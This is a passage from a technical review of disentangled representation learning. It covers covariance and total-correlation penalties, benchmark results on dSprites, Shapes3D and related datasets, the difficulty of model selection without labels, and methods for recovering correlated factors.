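Without pairs, even an exactly Gaussian output does not guarantee that an encoder has recovered the factors. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral that turns each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, which mixes the factors nonlinearly but leaves their Gaussian distribution intact. In simulations with pairs, VICReg, which constrains the covariance, and SIGReg, which constrains the whole distribution, recovered up to 2,048 factors almost equally well, with a linear readout explaining over 99.9% of the variance. SIGReg did better with heavy-tailed factors.

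Klindt and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds only for Gaussian factors. For images of a simulated two-jointed arm, the linear fit between the true angles and the representation reached 0.95 when they sampled the angles from a Gaussian, but at most 0.50 when the angles came from recorded movements of a trained controller. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) adds that factors such as a viewing direction, which lies on a sphere, need a different target distribution.

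Neither the penalty nor the pairs remove the rotation $Q$. Barlow Twins compares coordinates across views, much as lagged covariances compare them across time, but its loss can still favor a mixture of the factors over the factors themselves. Suppose two linearly mixed factors have correlations across views of 0.9 and 0.3. The loss is 0.50 for the true axes and $0.32+0.18\lambda$ after a 45-degree rotation, so the mixture has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ below 1. VICReg's loss is the same for both.

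*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) fixes the rotation by using how the observations depend on the encoder's outputs, as well as the outputs' distribution. It rotates a trained encoder's outputs until each one influences as few observed variables as possible, a form of the sparsity condition from the previous section. The proof requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. On encoders trained from pixels, the result matched a rotation fitted with the true factors. Methods that used only the outputs' distribution failed, including FastICA, which left the factors nearly as mixed as before. The comparison is informative because every method started from the same outputs, although the tests use simulated or rendered scenes.

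*Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues, 2024) runs the opposite experiment, adding VICReg's variance and covariance terms, without the pairs, to ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. Average accuracy on eight other image collections rose from 62.3% to 68.0% for one architecture and by about one percentage point for two others. Like the Clevr-4 results of De Plaen and colleagues, this is evidence that the penalty preserves information that a network trained only on class labels could discard, but not that any factor has its own coordinate.

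## Benchmarks on synthetic images with independent factors

Because Barlow Twins and VICReg learn from paired views, it is hard to tell how much their correlation terms contribute. In other experiments, a network trains on single images without labels, and researchers use the recorded factors only to score the coordinates after training.

### Images with every combination of factors

Most of this work uses three datasets. One is dSprites, the 2D Shapes collection from the opening section. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* gives the sizes of the other two.

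| Dataset | Images | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape, size, orientation, horizontal and vertical position |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | hue of floor, wall and object; size, shape, orientation |
| Cars3D | 17,568 | car model, camera elevation, camera direction |

Each collection has exactly one image for every combination of factor values, so the factors are independent when images are drawn at random. A representation with one coordinate per factor would therefore have no correlations to penalise. If the factors were correlated, the penalty would penalise this representation even though it is the correct one.

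### The original DIP-VAE results

On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues compared their two covariance penalties with an ordinary VAE and with the *β-VAE* of Irina Higgins and colleagues. A β-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the VAE objective by a number β greater than 1. That term is the sum of the information the code carries about the image and the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independence but also removes information about the image from the code.

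In the table, Z-diff is the older score by Higgins and colleagues. A flaw in it led Kim and Mnih to devise the FactorVAE score. Kumar and colleagues introduced SAP. For a continuous factor, SAP fits a straight line on each coordinate, then takes the share of variance explained by the best coordinate and subtracts the share explained by the second-best. It then averages these gaps over the factors.

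| Method | Z-diff | SAP | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 81.3 | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, weight 10 | 98.7 | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weight 5 | 95.3 | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weight 500 | 98.0 | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I has more than four times the SAP score of the ordinary VAE at nearly the same reconstruction error, which is the best early evidence that penalising covariance helps. The size of the improvement depends on which score is used. DIP-VAE-I has the highest Z-diff, but the β-VAE with β = 60 separated the factors better when Kumar and colleagues varied one coordinate at a time and looked at the decoded images, although its images were hazy blobs. They attributed DIP-VAE-I's relatively low SAP score to its variance term, which can split factors. The table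 has one number for each setting and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

On CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs, DIP-VAE-I also had a higher SAP score than the ordinary VAE, 3.69 compared with 0.35. These scores appear to be percentages, so even the best method, DIP-VAE-II at 3.93, was far from giving each labelled attribute its own coordinate.

### More than 12,000 models

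Locatello and colleagues repeated such comparisons on a much larger scale in 2019. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training.

The methods were β-VAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information into the code. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both penalise total correlation. FactorVAE estimates it by training a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, while β-TCVAE estimates it from the batch. The datasets were the three above, SmallNORB, and three variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Every model used the same small convolutional network with a ten-coordinate code and trained for 300,000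 steps.

To check whether the penalties worked as intended, Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the codes. For a Gaussian with correlation matrix $P$, total correlation is

$$-\tfrac12\log\det P,$$

which for two coordinates is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.51 when $\rho=0.8$. The estimate depends only on correlations, so it is zero for a position and its square.

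Stronger penalties generally lowered this number for the sampled codes but usually raised it for the means, which serve as the representation. The rise was sharp for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and smaller for FactorVAE. Noise can make samples and means diverge in this way, as in the earlier example of two coordinates whose means are identical but whose samples have a correlation of only 0.1. Unused coordinates may also contribute, since correlation ignores scale and a mean that barely moves can still correlate strongly with another. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly and kept them nearly uncorrelated. DIP-VAE-II did so on Shapes3D but not on dSprites.

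Locatello and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in disentanglement scores the method alone predicts, and how much the method and penalty strength predict together. The top row of the table gives their averages over six scores and seven datasets. Each of the other rows is an average, over the datasets, of their figures for one score.

| Score | Method | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
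|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 37% | 59% | 41% |
| DCI disentanglement | 40% | 73% | 27% |
| MIG | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| FactorVAE score | 41% | 57% | 43% |

They concluded that seed and penalty strength matter more than the method. Together, seed and strength account for 63% of the variation in scores and the method for 37%, but strength alone adds only 22 percentage points. These figures are averages, and the shares vary widely between datasets. For DCI disentanglement, the method explained 71% of the variation on SmallNORB but 21% on Shapes3D, where adding strength raised the figure to 78%. No method was consistently best, and a poor penalty strength with a good seed often beat a good strength with a bad seed.

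### Choosing a model without labels

A large spread between runs would do little harm if users could identify the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities for this purpose: reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler term, the full VAE objective and the total correlation of the sampled codes. None was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. The result for total correlation is the most informative, because several of the methods are designed to reduce it.

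They also tested whether good settings carry over from a labelled dataset to an unlabelled one. They picked the method and strength that did best by one score on one dataset, trained a model with those settings on a new seed, and compared it with a model picked at random. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the score changed as well, which is little better than chance. Even if settings had carried over reliably, a user would still not have known which seed to keep.

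In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed selecting models by how well networks trained from different seeds agree. They assume that disentangled networks resemble one another, while entangled networks each mix the factors differently. Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) trains several networks with the same settings and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it computes the similarity of every coordinate in one network to every coordinate in the other, ignoring sign. The score is high when each informative coordinate has exactly one strong match. If two networks have two matching coordinates each, the score is 1. If one network's two coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, every similarity is about 0.7 and the score falls to about 0.35. A network's final score is the median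 over its comparisons.

In tests on 5,400 models from the same six methods, UDR performed about as well as scores that use labels. In their 2020 follow-up, Locatello and colleagues accepted that UDR may help to select stable settings but still called unsupervised model selection unsolved. UDR needs many training runs, and because it measures agreement between them rather than correctness, the score will be high even if every seed learns the same mixture of two factors.

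Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, found a more direct indicator. Their method estimates how much information each coordinate shares with all the others together,

$$\sum_i I(z_i;\,z_{\setminus i}),$$

where $z_{\setminus i}$ is the code without coordinate $i$. The sum is zero only under mutual independence. Across models trained on dSprites and on simulated signals from a particle accelerator, its logarithm had a correlation of −0.82 with MIG, so more independent codes tended to be more disentangled. But all these models came from a single method, and their encoders may share a preference for the right axes that independence does not supply.

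An ablation in the same paper fits this interpretation. When Yeats and colleagues minimised the unweighted sum, the coordinates became more independent, but their variances fluctuated during training. MIG improved when they weighted each term by the coordinate's entropy power, which for a Gaussian variable is its variance. Both versions of the loss are zero when the coordinates are independent, so the gain probably comes from the weighting's effect on training rather than from independence itself. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another selection method and described the problem as still open.

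### Uncorrelated coordinates that share information

In these experiments, DIP-VAE-I comes closest to testing the correlation penalty directly. If correlation between the means were the reason the other methods failed to separate the factors, DIP-VAE-I should have scored higher than they did.

Locatello and colleagues extended their study to more than 14,000 models by adding MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm. DIP-VAE-I was comparable to the other methods on every score except the interventional robustness score, on which it was consistently lower. This score measures how far a coordinate can move when someone changes a factor that the coordinate should ignore. Like the other methods, DIP-VAE-I did not reliably produce disentangled representations.

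The coordinates of DIP-VAE-I were not independent either. As the penalty grew stronger, the average mutual information between them rose, even though their correlations stayed low. Locatello and colleagues attributed the rise to the requirement that every mean have a variance of one. The dSprites images vary in five factors, and this requirement makes all ten coordinates vary with them. Ten smooth functions of five factors cannot all be independent, but they can be uncorrelated. For example, a position measured from the image's center is uncorrelated with its square.

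One DIP-VAE-I model trained on Shapes3D had a DCI disentanglement of 0.94 but a MIG of only 0.33. A FactorVAE model that looked about equally well separated scored 0.77 and 0.66, respectively. MIG falls when two coordinates share a factor, whereas DCI disentanglement falls only when one coordinate mixes several factors. The DIP-VAE-I scores therefore fit the problem Kumar and colleagues had warned about, in which one factor is split across coordinates. Uncorrelated coordinates can each encode almost only one factor, but whether they do depends on influences other than the penalty, including the seed.

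The test is imperfect because DIP-VAE-I weighted its variance term ten times as heavily as its covariance term. Forcing the spare coordinates to vary may have lowered its MIG and SAP scores, but that would not explain its ordinary results on DCI disentanglement, which does not penalise splitting. Yeats and colleagues left DIP-VAE-I out of their comparison, arguing that it implicitly assumes the number of factors is known. They included DIP-VAE-II, which did worst on average on the accelerator data and tended to trail on dSprites.

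### Were the tests too narrow?

The 2019 study may have underrated some methods by limiting their penalty strengths. Its largest weight for DIP-VAE-II was 50, while the SAP score of 0.525 in Kumar and colleagues' table came from a weight of 500. For β-VAE, the largest weight was 16 in the 2019 study and 60 in Kumar and colleagues' paper. Locatello and colleagues explained that they had fixed the ranges before seeing results, to avoid tuning on labels, and acknowledged that particular methods might have done better with other values. They also left out a penalty on third-order averages that Kumar and colleagues had used with DIP-VAE-II on dSprites.

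Locatello and colleagues also used smaller batches, with 64 images for every method, whereas Kumar and colleagues had used 400 on dSprites. For ten independent coordinates of variance one, sampling noise alone adds about 1.4 to the off-diagonal sum at a batch size of 64 and 0.2 at 400, so the larger batch gives a much clearer signal. These differences don't explain DIP-VAE-I's poor results, though, because its original weight of 10 was within the tested range and its means did become uncorrelated.

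Using a single small network is a more serious limitation. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Disentanglement Challenge*, won a competition on robot-arm images by keeping FactorVAE's penalty and improving reconstruction. They used a larger network with 256 coordinates and trained it for longer. Increasing training from 30,000 to a million steps raised DCI disentanglement from 0.14 to 0.52 and MIG from 0.06 to 0.39. They reported no repeated seeds, so luck may account for part of the gain. If the gain holds up, unsupervised training can produce better representations than results from the standard network suggest, but the improvement comes from longer training, since the penalty was the same throughout.

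The scores are open to dispute. When Qiao and colleagues increased the number of coordinates from 256 to 3,072, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.58 to 0.67 while MIG fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Duan and colleagues object that every such score presupposes one correct list of factors. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A network that learns one description loses points if the benchmark uses the other, although both may be equally useful.

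### An accidental preference for the right axes

The impossibility theorem implies that any success VAEs have at disentangling must come from the architecture, the training procedure or the data. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced much of it to the way VAE encoders add separate noise to each coordinate, which gives the noise a diagonal covariance matrix. Designers chose this for convenience. Without it, the VAE objective would have the same value for every rotation of the code, as long as the decoder undid the rotation.

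The mechanism is easiest to see close to a single image. Let $J_j$ be the change in the decoded image per unit change in coordinate $j$, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be that coordinate's noise variance. Noise adds about $\sum_j\sigma_j^2\lVert J_j\rVert^2$ to the squared reconstruction error. Reducing the noise is not free, because the Kullback–Leibler term contains $-\tfrac12\log\sigma_j^2$, which grows as the noise shrinks. If the encoder chooses the best noise level for each coordinate, what remains of the two costs is, up to a constant,

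$$\sum_j\log\lVert J_j\rVert.$$

Rotating the code changes these lengths. Suppose one factor changes the image by 4 units and another by 1 unit, in perpendicular directions in pixel space. On the true axes, the product of the lengths is 4. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate changes the image by about 2.9 units, so the product rises to 8.5 and the loss increases by $\log(8.5/4)\approx0.75$. In general, the product is smallest when the effects of the coordinates are perpendicular, so training favours those axes. Principal component analysis also picks perpendicular directions.

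This preference leads to the true factors only if their effects are perpendicular and differ in size. The benchmarks often come close to meeting this condition. Duan and colleagues give the example that moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it. But moving a round shape sideways changes the image exactly as much as moving it up or down. Every rotation of the two position axes then gives the same loss, so the local argument gives no reason to prefer horizontal and vertical axes to diagonal ones.

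The analysis by Rolínek and colleagues covers the ordinary VAE and β-VAE in the common case where the network fills some coordinates with pure noise and encodes the others precisely. Duan and colleagues argued, with supporting tests, that the analysis extends to the other methods except DIP-VAE-I. DIP-VAE-I is probably an exception because it does not allow any coordinate's mean to stay nearly constant across images. For the other methods, good scores may come more from the encoder's noise than from the added penalty. This would also help explain why methods with such different penalties had such similar results, and why agreement between seeds is informative.

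### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still follow the 2019 protocol. In May 2026, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* used it on Cars3D and Shapes3D, with ten seeds and the original ranges of penalty strength for β-VAE and β-TCVAE. Total-correlation penalties are still used both as baselines and as components of newer methods. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a sparsity term to FactorVAE, which raised the FactorVAE score on Cars3D from 0.708 to 0.752. DCI disentanglement rose only from 0.135 to 0.144, well within the baseline's spread of 0.030.

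The highest recent scores come from methods that rely on something other than correlation penalties. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses a generative network that gradually transforms noise into an image, guided by separate representations for the factors. On MPI3D-toy, a simulated version of the robot-arm images, it reached a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.710. The strongest VAE in the comparison scored 0.410 and 0.300. Some of this gap is probably due to a more powerful generator, because diffusion models, which also build images gradually from noise, came much closer to the flow-matching scores.

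*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) introduces Cliff, a method that does not require independent factors. It uses sharp jumps in the density of the data that line up with the coordinate axes to recover each factor in coarse steps. On Shapes3D, Cliff reached a DCI disentanglement of 0.80, with a spread of 0.03, and outscored β-VAE even though the jumps in that dataset are not pronounced. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which is based on recombining parts of images, clearly beat FactorVAE on Shapes3D and MPI3D.

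Constraints on the decoder are a further alternative. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, penalise interactions between coordinates in the generated image $G$:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}\right)^2.$$

For a smooth generator $G$, the Hessian Penalty is zero everywhere exactly when $G$ is a sum of functions of single coordinates, the additivity condition that can rule out rotations. On rendered scenes with four factors, a generator with twelve inputs came to use six of them, and the rest had almost no effect. In scenes with two objects, one input still changed the colour of both. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* reports better scores for its sparsity term than for the Hessian Penalty on Cars3D and MPI3D.

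Penalties on total correlation still match or beat a newer method on some measures. *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares VAEs with invertible networks that order their coordinates by entropy. On dSprites, the invertible networks matched β-TCVAE on MIG and scored lower on DCI, but their results varied a tenth as much between seeds. On Shapes3D, they led on DCI, with 0.52 against 0.42 for β-TCVAE, but trailed three VAEs on MIG because they spread each hue over two coordinates. Two coordinates are a natural way to represent a circular quantity such as hue, and they can be uncorrelated even when each nearly determines the other.

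Because results vary so little between seeds, it matters much less which run a user keeps. The penalty strength still matters, and finding the best weight required the true factors. On dSprites, a weight of 0.1 worked best, while a weight of 1 gave weaker results that depended heavily on the seed. On Shapes3D, a weight of 1 gave the highest DCI score of all the models.

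## Experiments in which the true factors are correlated

In the synthetic benchmarks, every factor varies independently of the others. Now suppose that two factors, size $s_1$ and position $s_2$, each have variance one and a correlation of 0.8. A representation with one coordinate for each factor has the same correlation, and DeCov adds $0.8^2=0.64$ to the loss for the pair. The scaled sum and difference,

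$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},$$

have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero. They add nothing to the loss, although each of them changes with both factors.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the penalty when the factors are independent and have equal variance. Here the factors are correlated, and the mixture has a lower penalty than the correct representation. A larger weight therefore moves training further from the correct representation, and reconstruction error again doesn't counteract this.

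The conflict remains even when every variance is held at one. The uncorrelated pair closest to the true factors is $s_1-0.5s_2$ and $s_2-0.5s_1$, up to scale. Each coordinate explains only 80% of the variance of its own factor and has a correlation of 0.45 with the other factor.

### The same conflict inside a VAE

A VAE faces this problem even without an added penalty, because its prior treats the coordinates as independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that when the true factors are dependent but the prior treats the coordinates as independent, a model can match the distribution of the data only if its representation is entangled. In their running example of foot length and body height, a disentangled decoder that receives independent coordinates will generate many tall people with tiny feet, whereas the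 data contain almost none.

The proof also implies that the average log-likelihood of a disentangled model is below the optimum by at least the total correlation of the factors, which is 0.51 for two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. VAEs maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, so the theorem doesn't determine the result of training, but it suggests a bias against the correct representation.

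If the goal is to compress the data, overall body size plus a small deviation is a good description of such people. Träuble and colleagues want separate coordinates because the correlation may change in another population, and because a user may want to vary one factor alone. They also want them for fairness, since a coordinate that mixes a protected attribute with a relevant one is a poor input to a decision that must ignore the protected attribute.

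### Correlations planted in image benchmarks

To see what training does in practice, Träuble and colleagues took Shapes3D, dSprites and the robot-arm images of MPI3D and changed how often each combination of factor values appeared. For one chosen pair of factors, they sampled values with probability

$$p(c_1,c_2)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{(c_1-\alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ puts the two factors on a common scale. All the other factors stayed uniform and independent. A smaller width $\sigma$ concentrates the images more tightly around a diagonal line. The widths were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the factors' range, which for factors with many evenly spaced values gives correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

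They trained the six VAE methods from the 2019 study of Locatello and colleagues at six penalty strengths with five seeds each, for 180 models per setting and 2,880 across all settings. They trained another 1,380 models on paired images, for a total of 4,260.

The clearest case is a version of Shapes3D in which object size correlates with azimuth, the viewing angle, at $\sigma=0.2$. Of the 180 models trained on it, the one with the highest DCI disentanglement separated the other factors well but mixed these two. One coordinate changed size and azimuth together, along the diagonal where most training images lay, and another captured the smaller variation across the diagonal. These coordinates correspond to the sum and difference in the worked example.

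To get a measure that covers all the models, Träuble and colleagues computed how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. They then discarded links weaker than a threshold and scored each pair of factors by the highest threshold at which the two were still connected through shared coordinates. A higher score means the pair is harder to separate. The last column gives the median score for the other pairs of factors.

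| Correlated pair | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation | Other pairs, $\sigma=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. A version of the score based on mutual information rose more steeply on dSprites, from 0.14 to 0.34, but again barely changed on MPI3D. The models may have separated the joints of the arm so poorly to begin with that correlation could not make the separation much worse. Weak correlations did little harm on any of the three datasets.

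On Shapes3D, the score of FactorVAE, which penalises total correlation, rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 at $\sigma=0.2$. The β-VAE rose from 0.08 to 0.38, and AnnealedVAE from 0.11 to 0.32. A direct penalty on dependence thus worked best when the factors were independent and did the most damage when they were correlated. The two DIP-VAE variants, which penalise covariance, averaged 0.33 at $\sigma=0.2$, slightly below the overall mean, so there is no sign here that covariance penalties are worse than the other methods. Every method tested had the independent prior, and several may also have followed the principal components of the images, as Rolínek and colleagues found for ordinary VAEs. If two correlated factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, those components are their sum and difference.

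The usual scores did not reveal the problem when Träuble and colleagues averaged them over all the factors. They showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether computed on correlated or uncorrelated images. When the scores were restricted to the two correlated factors, DCI disentanglement fell as the correlation grew, but the others barely changed. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' earlier conclusion, from a small test on rendered faces, that β-TCVAE can cope with correlated factors, because they relied on MIG, one of the scores that missed the mixing here.

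The mixed representations still encoded the factors. The best Shapes3D model could reconstruct images of large objects at small azimuths, a combination with practically zero probability in training, and its codes for these images extended the pattern of the training codes. The only problem was that the axes did not align with the factors, which suggests that a little extra information could correct them.

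### Repair with 100 labels, or with pairs

Träuble and colleagues tested such a correction on trained models. They used a small set of images labelled with the two correlated factors, found the coordinate most important for predicting each factor, and fitted a linear regression from these two coordinates to the two factors. They then replaced the two coordinates with the regression's predictions.

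| Labels | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and azimuth, $\sigma=0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Size and azimuth, $\sigma=0.4$ | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One hundred labels for a dataset of 480,000 images were enough for nearly all of the possible improvement. At $\sigma=0.4$ the correlated pair of factors became almost as separate as the other pairs, which scored 0.08, but at $\sigma=0.2$ some mixing remained.

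Linear regression fails when the mixture involves more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. For those cases the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labels. The network lowered the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and azimuth. The labelled images for this test came from a distribution without the correlation, so they supplied uncorrelated examples as well as the names of the factors.

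Paired images worked better still and needed no labels, though the pairs are side information, like the views used by Barlow Twins. The two images in a pair differed in exactly one factor, and training forced the encoder to give both images the same values on every coordinate it estimated to be unchanged. The representation by $u$ and $v$ cannot satisfy this constraint, because changing the size alone changes both. Models trained on such pairs often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, even when the pairs followed the planted correlation. In one variant this held at $\sigma=0.1$, a correlation of about 0.94.

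### Independence among examples that share a factor value

Labels for every factor don't help if the penalty still demands independence. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked this out for two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. A model sees a noisy measurement of each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and learns from labels to predict each factor from its own coordinate. The table compares three training objectives, first on data like the training data and then on data without the correlation. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but these figures match 0.1.)

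| Objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 | Estimate of $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% | $0.81x_1+0.14x_2$ |
| Labels and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | $1.07x_1-0.46x_2$ |
| Labels and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | $x_1$ |

When trained with labels only, the model uses $x_2$ to reduce the noise in its estimate of $s_1$, because the two factors usually agree. This helps on correlated data but hurts when the correlation is gone. Enforcing independence is much worse on both kinds of data, because the model has to subtract part of $x_2$ from $x_1$, similar to the pair $s_1-0.5s_2$ and $s_2-0.5s_1$ above.

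The failure extends beyond linear models. Funke and colleagues proved that if two factors share information and two modules share none, at least one module must lose information about its factor. If each module determined its factor completely, the modules would share at least as much information as the factors do. Neither more labelled data nor a different architecture can prevent this loss.

Their alternative is to require independence only among examples that have the same value of a factor:

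$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0.$$

Among images of the same size in the opening example, the size coordinate is constant, so the correct representation meets the condition however strongly size and position correlate overall. The coordinates $u$ and $v$ both vary with position, in opposite directions, and their correlation among these images is −1. The condition must hold both for equal sizes and for equal positions. The pair $s_1$ and $s_2-0.8s_1$ is uncorrelated overall and satisfies the condition for equal sizes, but its covariance among images with equal positions is −0.29.

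Grouping images by size requires labels for size, so an unsupervised method can't use this solution. Funke and colleagues select the examples in a batch that share a label, shuffle the modules among them, and train the encoder against a second network, as Anica does, until that network can't distinguish real combinations from shuffled ones. The procedure works only for factors with discrete values, and it needs more computation as the number of factors and values grows. They avoided VAEs because the VAE objective would have pushed the modules back towards unconditional independence. Some models with labelled concepts also keep the dependence between the concepts and the rest of the representation.

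They tested the method on photographs of faces from CelebA, using subsets in which the correlation between the labels "male" and "smiling" ranged from 0 to 0.8. A classifier trained on labels alone failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling male faces, and the conditional method failed on 25%. The unconditional version seemed to do well when the test data reversed the correlation, but it did poorly on data like its training data. The conditional method also kept its advantage when only some of the images had labels.

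### Requiring that combinations be possible

A method without labels can still replace independence with a weaker requirement. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that every combination of the values each factor can take is possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. When every combination is possible, the *support* of the distribution (the set of values with non-zero probability) is said to *factorise*.

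Their penalty checks this for each pair of coordinates. It combines every value of one coordinate in the batch with every value of the other, finds the distance from each combination to the nearest real example, and keeps the largest distance:

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{z\in Z_i\times Z_j}\ \min_{z'\in Z_{ij}}\lVert z-z'\rVert.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the set of values of coordinate $i$ in the batch, and $Z_{ij}$ is the set of pairs that occur together. This penalty needs a reconstruction loss or a variance term to prevent collapse, as a covariance penalty does.

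The square and diamond from the section on identifiability show why this can work. If two factors fill a square between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, every combination of their values lies inside it and the distance is zero, even if most of the examples lie near the diagonal. In the diamond, combining the largest values of the two rotated coordinates gives a point outside the shape, 1.73 units from the nearest possible example. The criterion works only if the factors have a limited range, because with unbounded factors such as Gaussians, every combination remains possible after any rotation.

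Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on three benchmarks, with up to 14 correlation settings of increasing difficulty. Adding their penalty raised DCI disentanglement by up to 61% relative to existing VAE methods, and it improved classification under changed correlations by up to 28%. These are the largest gains, so they are weak evidence of the typical benefit. The penalty uses no labels, and it can replace the VAE's independent prior, which removes one source of the bias that Träuble and colleagues identified.

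The assumption holds less well when correlations are very strong. In the sampling formula above, a width of 0.2 makes the most mismatched combinations about 270,000 times less likely than matching ones, and at 0.1 they never occur in practice. A batch then contains no examples near two corners of the square, so the penalty is well above zero even for the true factors.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* builds on the same assumption and also trains without labels. The method encodes two images and makes a new code by taking each part at random from one of the two images' codes. One loss term uses a separately trained diffusion model to push the decoded image to look realistic. Another requires the encoder to recover the mixed code from that image, so that the decoder can't produce just any realistic picture.

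The method's DCI disentanglement score was 0.837 on ordinary Shapes3D, and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 with one, two and three correlated pairs of factors. The drop is smaller than the spread between seeds, which was 0.105 without correlation. The paper describes the setting as "0.1 correlation", but it follows the procedure of Roth and colleagues and labels the value $\sigma$, so 0.1 appears to be a width. If so, the correlation was about 0.94, and the result is impressive.

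There are two reasons for caution. First, when only one pair of factors is correlated, an average over six factors can hide a mixture, as it did for Träuble and colleagues, although this is less likely with three pairs. Second, it is unclear why the method works so well under such strong correlation. Exchanging the true factors between two images often creates combinations that are absent from the training data, and one might expect a diffusion model trained on those data to reject them. Diffusion models can generalise to new combinations, which is partly why the paper uses them. This may explain the result, but the experiment doesn't test it.

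### Correlations hidden inside a label

Conditioning on a label fails when the label is too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recognising activities from motion sensors. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and some users rarely walk briskly. Such subtypes, which they call *modes*, can correlate with the user even among recordings labelled "walking". They proved that requiring independence given the label then destroys information about the mode or the user. This is the argument of Funke and colleagues, applied to modes within a label.

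Their method needs labels for the main attributes but not for the modes. It clusters the representation within each label, treats the clusters as modes, enforces independence within each cluster, and repeats. Errors can compound, because if a cluster contains two modes, the penalty erases the difference between them, which makes the next clustering worse. To prevent this, the method learns information-preserving weights for the shuffled examples and uses them to decide which clusters to split.

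Hu and Chen introduced correlations into three image collections. In the first, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, the modes are the individual digits, and the other attribute is colour. In one case, 90% of the examples of one odd digit had one colour and 90% of the examples of another odd digit had the second colour, which is a correlation of 0.8 if the two digits are equally common. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images with the correlations reversed. Each task has two classes, so guessing gives about 50%.

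| Training objective | Digits | Clothing | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.2 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| Unconditional independence | 56.9 | 62.1 | 52.3 |
| Independence given the label (Funke and colleagues) | 58.5 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Factorised support (Roth and colleagues) | 66.5 | 66.2 | 46.8 |
| Independence given the discovered mode | 85.2 | 84.1 | 68.3 |

Every independence constraint that did not account for the modes did worse than no constraint. The tests favor the new method because they contain exactly the kind of correlation it addresses, but it also had the highest accuracy on four sets of sensor recordings whose correlations had not been added artificially.

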